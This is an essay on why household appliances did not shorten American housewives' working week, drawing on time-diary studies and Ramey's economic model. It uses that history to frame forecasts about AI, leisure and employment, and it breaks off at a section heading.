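# What the history of household appliances predicts about AI, leisure and jobs

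## Housework, appliances and how time use is measured

Between about 1900 and 1960, American households bought many appliances. The chores these machines took over became quicker, but the housewife's working week hardly changed. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan wrote in *Less Work For Mother?* (Invention & Technology) that the average American housewife did fifty to sixty hours of unpaid work a week in the early decades of the century, and that researchers with larger samples and better methods found the same range half a century later. The economic historian Joel Mokyr later called this the Cowan Paradox. How paradoxical it is depends on what counts as housework and how researchers count the hours.

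### What counts as home production

Economists call housework home production, and most define it as the economist Margaret Reid did in 1934. *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (Ramey 2008) uses Reid's definition: "those unpaid activities which are carried on, by and for the members" of a household, and which the household might replace with bought goods or paid services if its income, the market and its own inclinations allowed. In practice, an activity counts if the household could pay an outsider to do it. The BEA, the US government bureau that compiles the national accounts, applies the same rule. Cooking, child care and gardening count, but watching television doesn't, because nobody would pay someone else to do it for them.

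Washing dishes is home production when a housewife does it for her own family, but market work when her maid does it for pay, and the maid's wages enter national income. This distinction matters when reading early figures on housework. Ramey describes a survey of sixty Pennsylvania families between 1912 and 1914 in which the housewife worked 56 hours a week at home, while servants and other family members worked another 46. A reader who mistakes the total of 102 hours for the housewife's own will greatly overestimate how much her housework had fallen by the 1960s.

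Farm women's work is harder to classify. In the 1920s they did roughly ten hours a week of farm work on top of their housework, mostly without wages. *Gendered Change* (Ngai, Olivetti and Petrongolo, 2024) counts those hours as market work because the farm sold what the women helped to produce. Leisure is the time left after market work, home production, schooling and personal care such as sleeping and eating, so an hour that a researcher stops counting as home production usually counts as leisure.

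Someone who bakes a cake for pleasure is still doing home production under Reid's test, because a bakery sells cakes. Enjoyment is not part of the definition, and excluding enjoyable work would be a poor rule because it would exclude cooking first. In a 1920s study, 55 percent of farmwives named cooking as the household task they enjoyed most and 13 percent named child care. Laundry and cleaning ranked at the bottom, and people gave similar rankings in 1985.

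Playing with a child is hard to classify. It can count as housework because a parent could hire a sitter to do it, but many parents would call it leisure, and early researchers disagreed over whether an hour at the playground was work. Ramey leaves out both play and gardening so that her series matches the older studies. She reports that including play would add about half an hour to a housewife's week in 1965 and 2.2 hours in 2005. These amounts are small compared with fifty hours of housework a week, but they can be larger than the change from one decade to the next.

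Wood, in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, objects that Reid's test applies a market standard to work done outside the market. The objection is strongest for tasks that nobody sells, such as remembering that a child has outgrown her shoes. It matters less for the chores that appliances took over, because laundresses, cooks and cleaners all sold their labor.

### A washing day before taps and electricity

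Nineteenth-century housewives disliked laundry more than any other chore. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) reports that in 1890 only 24 percent of American houses had running water and none had central heating, so the average household carried about 7 tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water around the home in a year. A single wash took around fifty gallons of water (Scott, 2020, *“Forced selling”, domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America*), which weighs more than 400 pounds.

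The woman doing the wash carried water to the stove and heated it over a wood or coal fire. She rubbed the clothes on a scrubboard, with her hands and arms in caustic suds, then rinsed them, wrung them out by hand or with a hand-cranked wringer, and hung them on a line. She then ironed them with heavy flatirons that she had to keep reheating on the stove. Housewives called washday Blue Monday, and the ironing often took up Tuesday as well. In 1900, 98 percent of households still used a scrubboard, which cost 12 cents.

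Christine Frederick, a writer on household efficiency, recalled that around 1910 she spent almost an hour a day cleaning and filling seven oil lamps in her Long Island home (quoted in Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024, *The Household Equipment Revolution*).

### When the machines arrived

Pipes, wires and machines spread over about half a century. No single series covers all of them, so the table below combines several. The rates for 1920 come from econlife's blog post *Technology and the Gender Gap* (2014) and are best treated as approximate. The rates for the end of the 1920s come from the Oregon History Project. The US Census Bureau counted refrigerators directly for 1940, and *Living Standards in U.S*, a 1951 newspaper report on Papers Past, compares the bureau's 1940 and 1950 results.

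| Equipment | Arrival | Share of American homes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric lighting | Home wiring began in the 1880s | 35% in 1920, 79% in 1940, 94% in 1950 | econlife; Papers Past |
| Running water | Cities first, farms last | 24% in 1890, 85% in 1950 | Greenwood and colleagues; Papers Past |
| Washing machine | Electric from about 1908, automatic from 1938 | 8% in 1920, 20% at the end of the 1920s, 52% in 1941 | econlife; Oregon History Project; Invention & Technology |
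| Vacuum cleaner | Affordable portable models by 1910 | 9% in 1920, 28% at the end of the 1920s, 70% in 1960 | econlife; Oregon History Project; Invention & Technology |
| Mechanical refrigerator | After the electric washer | 1% in 1920, 44% in 1940, about 80% in 1950 | econlife; Census Bureau; Papers Past |
| Microwave oven | Patent application in 1945 | Entered homes in the 1970s | Adamopoulou and colleagues |

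The 52 percent figure for washing machines in 1941 includes families who used a coin-operated machine in the basement of their apartment house. That probably explains Scott's claim that washers had fallen behind refrigerators by 1940. Local counts can also be a poor guide to national ownership. A 1926 market survey of Zanesville, Ohio, found that slightly more than half of households owned a vacuum cleaner, about twice the national share at the end of the decade.

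The widest gap was between town and country. In Illinois, 1 percent of farms had electricity in 1920 and almost half had it in 1940, when 98.5 percent of city dwellers did, according to the Illinois State Museum's *At Home...in a Century of Progress*. In 1950 the Census Bureau found running water in almost all urban homes, but only 43 percent of farm homes had it piped indoors. Complete plumbing, meaning hot and cold piped water, a bathtub or shower, and a flush toilet, took longer to spread. Nearly half of homes lacked it in 1940, a third in 1950 and a sixth in 1960, according to the Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables*.

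The microwave came too late to be relevant to the puzzle of the 1920s and 1960s. Its first buyers were restaurants, which paid $2,000 to $3,000 for a machine six feet high.

### How a time diary works

To find out whether any of this equipment gave people free time, researchers need to know how long people worked before and after they had it, and people are poor judges of that. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) explains that respondents asked about their weekly hours have to decide what the activity includes, remember every episode of it and add up the lengths, all in a few seconds. Their answers often add up to more than the 168 hours in a week. Ramey cites surveys in which people's estimates for their various activities totalled between 187 and 250 hours. Respondents seem to count overlapping activities twice, or to give answers that make them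 look good.

In a time diary, respondents list what they did, in order, through a whole day, and the researcher adds up the time. The entries have to fill exactly 24 hours, so an extra hour of ironing leaves an hour less for something else. For the American Time Use Survey, the government's current diary survey, interviewers phone people and go through the previous day with them, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. Each person reports only one day, so researchers build an average week by combining people who reported on different days.

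Recall questions and time diaries give very different results for housework. Between 1998 and 2001, researchers used both methods with the same people to measure time spent on nine household tasks. Women estimated 32 hours a week but recorded 17 in their diaries, while men estimated 23 and recorded 10. Counting housework done while mainly doing something else narrowed the gap by only three hours for women and two for men, and asking about "yesterday" instead of last week did not narrow it. A historian who compared recalled hours from one decade with diary hours from a later one could therefore find a fall of fifteen hours a week in women's housework that came entirely from the change in method.

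Some researchers think the overestimate is partly a statistical artifact, at least for paid work, where it is only 5 to 10 percent. Jerry Jacobs argued that people who report unusually long weeks will naturally record more ordinary ones in a diary because of regression to the mean. Robinson and colleagues reply that the gap in paid hours rose from 1.3 hours in 1965 to 6.2 in 1985, then fell to 2.4 in 2003–07, while a fixed statistical effect should stay about the same. Regression to the mean also can't easily explain the housework gap, which is a difference between averages for a whole group.

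Diaries can be inaccurate because people forget what they did and fill the gaps with what they usually do, and a few lie. Only about 56 percent of those approached for the American survey between 2003 and 2007 took part. The survey also mainly records one activity at a time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2004), which sponsors it, explained that interviewers ask people who were doing two things at once which was the primary one, so an hour of cooking while a baby sleeps next door is recorded as cooking. Diaries also don't measure how tiring the hours were or how much clean laundry they produced, and Ramey cautions that constant hours do not imply constant effort or output.

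### Whose time the diaries recorded

Large-scale time-diary research in the United States began with the Purnell Act of 1925, which paid for studies by the Bureau of Home Economics in the US Department of Agriculture. More than 3,000 housewives recorded everything they did for seven days. Idaho's researchers used five-minute units and sorted the entries into ten classes, from food and clothing to sleep and leisure. Hildegarde Kneeland reported in a 1929 article, reproduced by the USDA, that the first 2,000 or so women averaged slightly over 51 hours of homemaking a week and that a third of them spent more than 56.

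Kneeland reported that most of these women were middle-class farm and village women already in touch with the colleges' extension services, with a smaller number of club-women from towns and cities. The big-city sample was narrower. IPUMS's *1930/31 Time Diary Data from College Educated Women in the United States*, the announcement of a public data release, describes it as 692 married graduates of the Seven Sisters, a group of elite women's colleges, and only 75 of their complete diaries have turned up in the archives. Maud Wilson's Oregon study, the most detailed, covered only white women. The studies include few poor families from city tenements, women with jobs or single women, and housewives recorded most of the information about husbands and children.

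Economists disagree about how much this distorts the averages. Glen Cain suspected that the busiest women had no time to keep diaries, which would make the early figures too low. Ramey replies that busier people are the most likely to respond to time-use surveys. One check on racial differences is a 1943 study of small-town Mississippi, in which 80 white and 80 Black homemakers both averaged around 53 hours a week, although most of the Black families had no water supply in the house. Ramey also finds no firm evidence that poorer wives worked longer. They had fewer rooms to clean, and many had to put up with more dirt. But 160 women in one state cannot represent the country, and Ramey's estimates for employed women are based on far less data than those for housewives.

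Nationally representative time diaries start with a 1965 University of Michigan survey. Joann Vanek's 1973 dissertation compared that survey with twelve of the Purnell studies, which gave the puzzle its modern form. More national surveys followed in the 1970s and 1980s. For one in 1985, University of Maryland researchers collected data from over 5,300 people aged 12 and over, according to the National Academies. The American Time Use Survey began in January 2003 and interviewed about 21,000 people in its first year. Phipps and Vernon, in *Twenty-Four Hours*, call it the country's first ongoing, federally funded and nationally representative survey of its kind. Its categories differ from those of the 1920s, but Ramey checked the links between them against two small studies that reused older classification schemes, and the estimates were close.

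### Three forecasts for AI

People use the history of household appliances to forecast that AI will bring more leisure, fewer jobs, or the same hours with more output.

People have hoped that household appliances would bring more leisure since the appliances first appeared. In 1912 Thomas Edison told *Good Housekeeping* that electricity would make the housewife "rather a domestic engineer than a domestic labourer", though he expected her to spend the saved energy on broader and more constructive work. A 1920 article in the *Ladies' Home Journal* put the time saved for a family of four at 18.5 hours a week, and Frederick advised salesmen to ask of every device whether it gave the customer more leisure. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes made a similar forecast for work in general, predicting a working day of about three hours. Applied to AI, the forecast is that people who can finish their work sooner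 will stop sooner, and time diaries would show a fall in total hours of work.

The forecast of fewer jobs is based on the decline in domestic servants. Paid household workers became scarcer as appliances spread, and Greenwood and colleagues presume that appliances were part of the reason, although historians disagree about how many servants lost their jobs and how many left for better ones. If AI repeats the pattern, employment will shrink in the occupations whose tasks it can do, whatever happens to everyone else's hours.

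Cowan wrote that the vacuum cleaner raised productivity without significantly cutting the time each worker spent. The sociologist Daminger discussed the same history in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, responding to claims that chatbots such as ChatGPT would transform household work. She wrote that the saved time had gone to shopping, child care and higher standards of cleanliness. On this view, AI will increase output by cutting the time each task takes, but the working week will stay the same length.

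More than one of these predictions can come true in the same house. For example, when a family in the 1920s bought a vacuum cleaner and stopped employing a maid, a paid job disappeared and the wife did more housework than before.

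## Time saved on a task and time saved in a week

A washing machine shortens each load of laundry. Whether it also shortens the week depends on how much laundry the household then does. The relation between the two is true by definition:

total time = output × time per unit

Output is the amount of work finished in a week, such as pounds of clothes washed and ironed. Time per unit is the human time each pound takes. If a machine halves that time, a family that washes as much as before spends half as many hours a week on laundry. If the family starts washing twice as much, it spends the same hours as before and has more clean clothes. Time diaries record hours but not pounds of laundry, so historians have to calculate output from hours and time per unit.

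### A timed wash on an electrified farm

In 1945–46 the Rural Electrification Administration, which brought power lines to American farms, studied how twelve farm wives did their laundry before and after they got electrical equipment. Each woman carried a pedometer. Adamopoulou and colleagues give the results for a 38-pound load washed by one of the women, Mrs Verett.

| | Before electricity | After electricity | Ratio |
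|---|---|---|---|
| Washing | 4 hours | 41 minutes | 5.9 |
| Ironing | 4.5 hours | 1.75 hours | 2.6 |
| Both | 8.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.5 |
| Distance walked | 6,303 feet | 665 feet | 9.5 |

Suppose she did one such load a week. Her laundry would take as long as before only if she washed and ironed 3.5 times as much, about 133 pounds instead of 38. If she doubled the amount, she would spend 4.9 hours a week on laundry, 3.6 hours less than before.

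The equipment sped up washing far more than ironing, so ironing's share of laundry time rose from about half to almost three-quarters. If Mrs Verett did no extra ironing, she could wash nearly ten loads a week before her total got back to 8.5 hours. Once a household had the machines, its laundry hours depended mostly on how much it ironed.

These ratios come from one woman and one load of laundry, so they don't measure the effect of a washing machine on the average household. The results list the earlier method as handwashing, but Mrs Verett already had a gas-powered washer, so a woman with only a scrubboard may have needed more than four hours. The new equipment also included a dryer, an electric iron and a water system with a heater, so nobody can say how much of the saving came from the washer and how much from not having to carry and heat water.

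### Vanek's comparison

If time per load fell this much in millions of homes, diaries from before and after should show fewer hours of work, unless households did enough extra work to offset the savings. Joann Vanek compared the Purnell studies with the 1965 survey and found no difference. In her 1974 *Scientific American* article, *Time Spent in Housework*, she concluded that women with paid jobs did less housework than their mothers and grandmothers had, while women without paid jobs did just as much. The web page *household appliances* gives her figures for full-time housewives as about 52 hours a week in 1924 and 55 in 1966.

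The early studies agree closely. Ramey, who went back to most of the originals, lists samples of 21 to 700 women. In all but one study, the averages fall between 47 and 56.5 hours of housework a week, with a weighted mean of 51.9. The exception is a 1927 study of 81 women with averages of about 60 hours, and Ramey suspects its author counted meals as housework. Studies from 1936, 1943 and 1953 found much the same hours as those from the 1920s. Farm and town women spent similar amounts of time on housework, though farm women also did farm work.

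Vanek also found that, among women living at the same time, those with electricity, plumbing and appliances spent as long on housework as those without. At least five of the original research teams had noticed the same thing. This evidence is stronger than the comparison across decades because the same researchers used the same categories for both groups of women.

Several economists still rejected her conclusion, arguing that the early diarists were not typical Americans. In 1996 the economist W. Keith Bryant tested that objection by reweighting the early data for education, family size and place of residence. He still found a fall of only about four hours a week between the 1920s and the late 1960s.

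### Ramey's estimates for the whole century

Ramey did a similar reweighting with better information about children. She started from Maud Wilson's Oregon study, whose original diaries no longer exist but whose published tables break down the results by the number and ages of the children. From the tables for 442 farm and town housewives she estimated this equation for weekly hours:

hours = 44.1 + 1.9 × (number of children) + 16.9 (if the youngest is under one) + 6.9 (if the youngest is between one and five) + 6.1 (if the woman had eight years of schooling or less)

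A woman with some high school and two children would do about 55 hours a week if the younger child were three, and about 65 if the younger were a baby.

Ramey then put census averages into the equation. In 1900 married housewives had an average of 1.94 children at home, 13 percent had a baby under one, and 95 percent had no more than eight years of schooling. With those figures, the equation gives 58 hours a week. By 1960 families were smaller and only 32 percent of housewives had so little schooling, and the equation gives 52.5 hours. The 536 housewives in the 1965 survey averaged 51.8 hours.

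The equation doesn't include appliances, so citing the 1900–1960 estimates alone as proof that appliances made no difference would be circular. The evidence is that an equation from 1920s Oregon predicts the 1965 result to within an hour. Ramey also ran the test in reverse, and an equation estimated from the 1965 diaries predicts 51.8 hours for Wilson's sample, whose women recorded 52.7.

When she added electricity and plumbing to the 1920s equation, their estimated effect was 0.0 hours a week, with a standard error of 1.8 hours. The data are therefore consistent with a true saving of about three hours a week, but not with the six hours that the laundry test might lead one to expect from laundry alone.

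The series is weakest at its start. Rising education accounts for almost four hours of the fall between 1900 and 1960, but Ramey assumed the 95 percent figure for 1900 because the census did not ask about grades completed until 1940. In her 1965 equation, the effect of little schooling is only 1.5 hours, with a standard error of 2.5. If that smaller effect had applied all along, education would account for about one hour of the fall, and housewives' hours would have changed even less than she estimates.

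Housewives were about 30 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 in 1900. Ramey's larger contribution was to estimate hours for everyone else.

| Weekly hours of home production | 1900 | 1965 | 1975 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–64 without paid jobs | 54.9 | 51.6 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| Women 18–64 with paid jobs | 14.3 | 26.8 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| All women 18–64 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 29.3 |
| All men 18–64 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
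| Everyone 18–64 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Whole population, including children | 16.4 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 18.5 |

Women's weekly housework fell by about 6 hours from 1900 to 1965 and by almost 12 from 1965 to 2005, so most of the fall came after the main appliances had spread. After 1975, hours changed little either for women with jobs or for women without. The average for all women kept falling because more of them had jobs, and women with jobs did about 15 fewer hours of housework than women without.

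The time employed women spent on housework nearly doubled between 1900 and 1965, despite the spread of labor-saving machines. In 1900 most employed women were single, and in 1930 more than 90 percent of single employed women still lived with relatives or as boarders, so their mothers and landladies cooked and cleaned for them. A 1931–32 study of more than 1,000 young office workers, teachers and nurses implies that single women did about seven hours of housework a week. By 1965 single women with jobs did 17 hours, and a much larger share of employed women were married. Ramey's figures for employed wives in the early decades come from much smaller samples of 69 women in Rhode Island in 1935 and 53 women in a 1952 study.

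Men's housework rose by 13 hours a week over the century. The 1920s figure comes from wives' records of their husbands' time, which show two or three hours a week. Ramey defends these low numbers by noting that a later study found wives' reports of husbands' housework accurate, and that men in the 1920s worked much longer hours for pay. She had no data for men in 1900, so she used the 1920s figure. That choice has little effect on the total. Doubling employed men's hours in 1900 would raise that year's average for everyone aged 18 to 64 by 1.4 hours. Changing all her doubtful assumptions about people other than housewives would raise it by 2.6 hours, which would turn a fall of 1.5 hours over the century into one of about four.

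Averaged over the whole population, time spent on homemaking rose by about two hours a week per person between 1900 and 2005, mostly because children became a smaller share of the population. Children under 18 do around four hours a week, and their share fell from 40 percent to 25 percent. Working-age adults did slightly less than before. NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008) summarizes the research.

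Ramey also found that between 1900 and 2005, hours of home production in the average household fell by 38 percent, while the number of people in it fell by 44 percent. She concludes that smaller households explain the whole fall in hours. But a kitchen floor takes as long to mop for two people as for four, so a smaller household should need more hours per person to keep up the same standard. If housework has large economies of scale, the machines may have saved some time even though hours per person held steady. These figures exclude paid servants, whose hours in private homes fell sharply over the same period.

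### Chores that shrank and chores that grew

Housewives spent about as much total time on housework in 1965 as in the 1920s, but the time they spent on particular chores changed. Ramey compared two groups from the 1920s with the housewives of 1965, and all three groups lived in households averaging just over four people.

| Weekly hours | Farm housewives, 1920s | Town housewives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
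|---|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and clearing up | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning and upkeep of the home and yard | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Clothes, including sewing | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Looking after children and other people | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel and other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Number of women | 559 | 154 | 536 |

Weekly time spent on cooking, cleaning and clothes fell from 44 hours on farms and 41 in towns to 33, a saving of 8 to 11 hours. Shopping, driving, paying bills and looking after people took up all the time saved. Cleaning took the same nine and a half hours in 1965 as in the 1920s, although most homes had acquired a vacuum cleaner in between. If the vacuum cleaner did make each room quicker to clean, women must have been cleaning more rooms or cleaning them more often.

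Some economists have argued that family care and travel are only partly work, so the shift toward them reduced the total amount of work. Ramey replies that women surveyed in the 1920s and in 1985 preferred cooking and sewing to family care and household management, and rated the latter about as low as laundry. On that evidence, the new mix of chores was, if anything, less enjoyable than the old one.

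In Ramey's figures, the time women spent on clothes fell from more than 11 hours a week in the 1920s to 6.9 in 1965. Her total includes mending and sewing, so the popular claim that laundry hours rose could still be true of washing and ironing alone. If, hypothetically, washing and ironing rose from 5.5 hours to 6.25, mending and sewing would have fallen from about six hours to less than one, as families bought clothes that women had once made or patched.

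Laundry hours in the example rise by 14 percent. If each load also became 3.5 times quicker, as in the farm test, households would have been washing and ironing roughly four times as much. The speed-up for the average family was probably smaller, because some families in the 1920s already had a washing machine or sent clothes out to a laundry, and many in 1965 had no dryer.

### The fall between 1965 and 1975

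In the next ten years married housewives' hours fell from 51.8 to 43.5, more than they had fallen in the previous sixty-five. Smaller families and more schooling explain little of it. After Ramey allowed for them, seven hours of the fall remained:

| Chore | Fall in weekly hours, 1965–1975 |
|---|---|
| Laundry and care of clothing | 3.0 |
| Cooking and clearing up | 2.0 |
| Shopping, management and other | 1.6 |
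| Cleaning and other housework | 0.5 |
| Child care | 0 |

Ramey considered several explanations without settling on one. She thought a change in survey method was an unlikely cause, because John Robinson was a key investigator in both surveys and tried to keep the categories the same. The large falls in time spent on cooking and clothing made her wonder whether frozen "TV dinners", dishwashers and polyester had done more to reduce housework than washing machines and vacuum cleaners. The birth control pill and the women's movement may also have changed how much housework women were willing to do.

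The pattern by chore favors new goods over a change in attitudes as the explanation, though not decisively. Laundry and cleaning were both among the least liked chores, so if women had stopped doing chores they disliked, time spent on cleaning should have fallen too, but it hardly changed. The three hours saved on clothes also fit what the farm test implies about ironing. In a household that already had a washer and an electric iron, most of the remaining laundry time went on ironing, so a fabric that needed little ironing could save more time than a better washing machine. But a change in attitudes could also have started with ironing, since a wife who no longer cared about crisp sheets could give it up more easily than cooking. The diaries contain no information about fabrics or attitudes.

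In 1975, women as a whole did almost nine hours less housework a week than in 1965, while men did about one hour more. Adults overall did four hours less, an unusual decline.

### Housework today

The decline later slowed. The Society Pages' *Interpreting changing household patterns* (2015), which covers American diaries from 1965 to 2012, describes a steep fall in women's housework and a smaller rise in men's, with much less change after 1985. Mothers and fathers both spent more time on child care.

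The latest figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which covers 2025. Women aged 15 and over spent 2.38 hours a day (16.7 hours a week) on household activities such as cooking, cleaning, gardening and paperwork, and men spent 1.58 hours a day (11.1 hours a week). On an average day 87 percent of women and 75 percent of men did some of this work.

Ramey's definition of home production is wider, so a comparison with her series has to add shopping and the care of other people.

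| Hours a day, 2025 | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household activities | 2.38 | 1.58 | 1.99 |
| of which housework, including laundry | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| of which cooking and clearing up | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Shopping and buying services | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Care of household members | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Care of people outside the household | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Total | 3.92 | 2.69 | 3.32 |

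The 2025 totals are about 27 hours a week for women, 19 for men and 23 for everyone. Ramey's estimate for all adults in 2005 was also about 23 hours. The two are only roughly comparable, because the 2025 figures include teenagers, gardening and play with children, which Ramey leaves out. Still, there is no sign of a large fall in the last twenty years. Women now spend about 12 hours a week on cooking, cleaning and laundry, against 33 for the housewives of 1965, but the 2025 figure covers all women, including students and those with full-time jobs.

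About 6,100 people took part in the survey in 2025, fewer than a third as many as in its first year. The survey also has no diaries for September 30 to November 11 because of the federal government shutdown. The bureau filled the gap by giving more weight to diaries from the rest of the quarter. It cannot measure how this affected the averages, although time use has varied little with the seasons in the past.

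### Evidence from outside the United States

American women's housework hours stayed roughly level while machines spread, but British evidence suggests they might have risen without the machines. Horrell and Humphries (2026), in *‘Elbow grease and yellow soap’*, found that working-class wives' housework increased substantially between the late eighteenth century and the middle of the twentieth, while the equipment in most of their homes hardly changed. Since the time needed for a given amount of housework was almost fixed, the extra hours must have gone into producing more, such as more cooked food and cleaner clothes.

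Horrell and Humphries had no diaries for the early period, so they used prices. Humphries took about 4,600 records of what people paid for board and lodging between 1270 and 1850 and estimated how much of the price went on women's labor. She then divided that cost by a woman's daily wage for casual work to estimate the hours that a respectable standard of living required. Her estimate is six to eight hours a day in the Tudor and early modern period, rising to 13 or more as lodgers came to expect laundry, heating and a clean room. The level is uncertain, since the figure for the 1830s drops to about nine hours a day if the work was skilled and earned 50% more than casual labor. Horrell and Humphries compared these trends with the working days of individual women described in surveys, autobiographies and oral histories.

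After appliances reached most homes in rich countries, the chores they helped with took less time almost everywhere. The Society Pages' *Evidence from Long-term Time-use Trends* (2015) used diaries from 14 developed countries over 50 years. Women's time on cooking, cleaning and laundry fell strikingly, while men's rose fairly consistently, but by less than women's fell. But Gershuny (1997) found in *Time for the family* that parents' child care time had doubled since 1961, and that mothers with full-time jobs in 1995 spent more time on it than mothers without jobs had in 1961.

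### Why experts still disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from a mistake by the economist Stanley Lebergott, who estimated that housewives' work fell by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966, seven times Ramey's figure. Ramey traced Lebergott's starting point to two sources. One was the survey of Pennsylvania families in 1912–14, where Lebergott mistook the hours worked by everyone in the household, including servants and relatives, for the housewife's own. This gave him more than 40 hours a week for preparing food and clearing up alone. The other was a book by the activist Charlotte Perkins Gilman, who wrote of a twelve-hour day of housework with six hours of cooking, numbers she had made up for a hypothetical example.

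According to Ramey, most economists who cite a large fall in housework time rely on Lebergott. Falls of that size still appear in recent work. Adamopoulou and colleagues (2024) put the average household's time on meals, laundry and cleaning at 58 hours a week in 1900 and 18 in 1975. Ramey's figure for married housewives in 1900 is also 58 hours, but it includes child care, shopping and household management. In the diaries of the 1920s, meals, laundry and cleaning took between 41 and 44 hours. Subtracting the falls in the table above gives about 27 hours for housewives in 1975. An average that included women with jobs would be lower, so the 18 hours for 1975 is less surprising than the 58 for 1900.

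The more serious challenge comes from Gershuny and Harms (2016). Their paper, *Housework now takes much less time*, used original diaries from the 1920s and early 1930s, many of them recovered from the US National Archives, while Vanek and Ramey had only the published tables to work from. The diaries included names and addresses, so Gershuny and Harms could find more than 93 percent of the women in the 1920 or 1930 census and learn about their families. They then compared these women with rural women in later surveys, covering 85 years in all.

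Gershuny and Harms found that the time women spent cooking and cleaning kept falling, partly offset by more time spent on child care and shopping, and they present this as a refutation of Vanek. To find the cause, they used an Oaxaca decomposition, which splits the difference between two groups' averages into two parts. One part comes from differences in the women's circumstances, such as how many children they had or whether they had a job. The other is the difference that would remain between women in the same circumstances. This second part accounted for most of the change. They call it behavioral and attribute it partly to labor-saving technology.

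Ramey, by contrast, attributes the whole fall in housewives' hours before 1965 to children and schooling. Much of the conflict disappears when we compare the same periods and chores. The 85 years include the big drop after 1965, which Ramey could not explain by family circumstances either. Her table also shows that, in households of the same size, time spent on cooking and clothing fell before 1965, while time spent on shopping and care rose to make up the difference. The two accounts still disagree about the net change before 1965. For that period I would trust Ramey's total more than the word "refute", since a fall in cooking and cleaning is compatible with a constant working week.

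Neither side could settle whether appliances caused the change. Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004) pointed out in *Appliances and their impact* that Vanek and her critics, including Gershuny and Robinson, had no direct data on which households owned appliances. The two sides' claims also differed partly in scope, since Vanek's covered the years from 1926 and her critics' covered routine housework from 1965 to 1985. Ramey reports that Bittman and his colleagues, using a 1997 Australian survey, found no link between owning appliances and spending less time on housework.

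That result doesn't rule out time savings, because households with more laundry are more likely to buy a dryer. If a family with three children and a dryer spends as many hours on laundry as a couple without one, the dryer may still have saved the family a good deal of time on a much larger load.

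## When a cheaper machine frees time and when it does not

A family that buys a dryer can use it to save time or to have more clean clothes. Ramey built a small model of that choice to check whether economic theory predicts a shorter housework week. In her model, a cheaper machine can shorten the week, lengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how easily machines can replace human hours (the elasticity of substitution).

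### Ramey's household

The household in the model values bought goods, home goods (meals, clean clothes, a tidy house) and leisure. It makes home goods from machines and hours of housework. It divides a fixed number of hours among paid work, housework and leisure, and spends its wages on bought goods and machines. Ramey left out saving and bargaining between husband and wife because neither matters for her point.

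In symbols, the household tries to make this sum as large as possible:

U = μ ln C + ν ln G + (1 − μ − ν) ln L

C is bought goods, G is home goods and L is leisure. The weights μ and ν express how much the household cares about the first two, and leisure gets the remaining weight. Taking logarithms makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. Home goods come from

G = [θK^ρ + (1 − θ)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

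where K is machines, H is hours of housework, and θ is the weight on machines. The budget is C + qK = wM, where M is hours of paid work, w is the hourly wage and q is the cost of renting one unit of machine. The elasticity of substitution, ε, equals 1/(1 − ρ). At an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent fall in the price of machines relative to wages raises the number of machines per hour of housework by 2 percent. An iron has a low elasticity, because somebody has to hold it. A dishwasher has a higher one, because it runs while the family does something else.

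When machines become cheaper or wages rise, Ramey's result is:

- if ε is above 1, paid hours rise relative to housework
- if ε is exactly 1, the ratio does not change
- if ε is below 1, paid hours fall relative to housework

With this utility function, the household always devotes the same share, ν, of its potential earnings to home goods. That share covers machines and housework, with each hour of housework valued at the wage the person could have earned. When machines get cheaper, the household uses more of them. At a high elasticity, it uses so many more that its total spending on machines rises, which leaves less of the share for housework. At a low elasticity, its spending on machines falls, and the household puts the difference into more housework.

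### A worked example

Take a household with 100 hours to divide, equal weights on the three goods, and equal weights on machines and labor. Ramey's equations then reduce to

H = 33.3 / (1 + (w/q)^(ε − 1))

If the units are chosen so that w/q starts at 1, housework takes 33.3/2, or 16.7 hours, paid work takes 50 hours and leisure takes 33.3. If machines then become four times cheaper relative to wages, w/q rises to 4. The table shows the result at three elasticities.

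| | Before | After, ε = 2 | After, ε = 1 | After, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housework, hours | 16.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 22.2 |
| Paid work, hours | 50.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 44.4 |
| Leisure, hours | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Home goods produced (before = 100) | 100 | 250 | 200 | 178 |
| Housework per unit of home goods (before = 1) | 1 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Housework per unit of output falls in every case, so the machines save labor even where total housework rises. At an elasticity of 1, time per unit halves, output doubles, and total housework stays the same. This roughly matches what happened to American housewives between the 1920s and 1965. Tastes in the model never change, so the family makes more only because home goods have become cheaper. The model doesn't address whether people also came to expect more.

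At an elasticity of 0.5, housework rises by a third. The family is still better off because its home goods now cost less, though each one still takes a good deal of someone's time.

The equal weights exaggerate the size of these changes, because they make machines half the cost of home goods at the start. Machines were a far smaller share for a household of 1900 with a 12-cent scrubboard. If spending on machines began at a tenth of the value of the housework hours, the same price change at an elasticity of 2 would cut housework from 30.3 hours to 23.8, a fall of about a fifth instead of three-fifths. When a machine is a small part of the cost of a chore, its price can fall a lot without raising or lowering housework hours much.

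### Why leisure never moves

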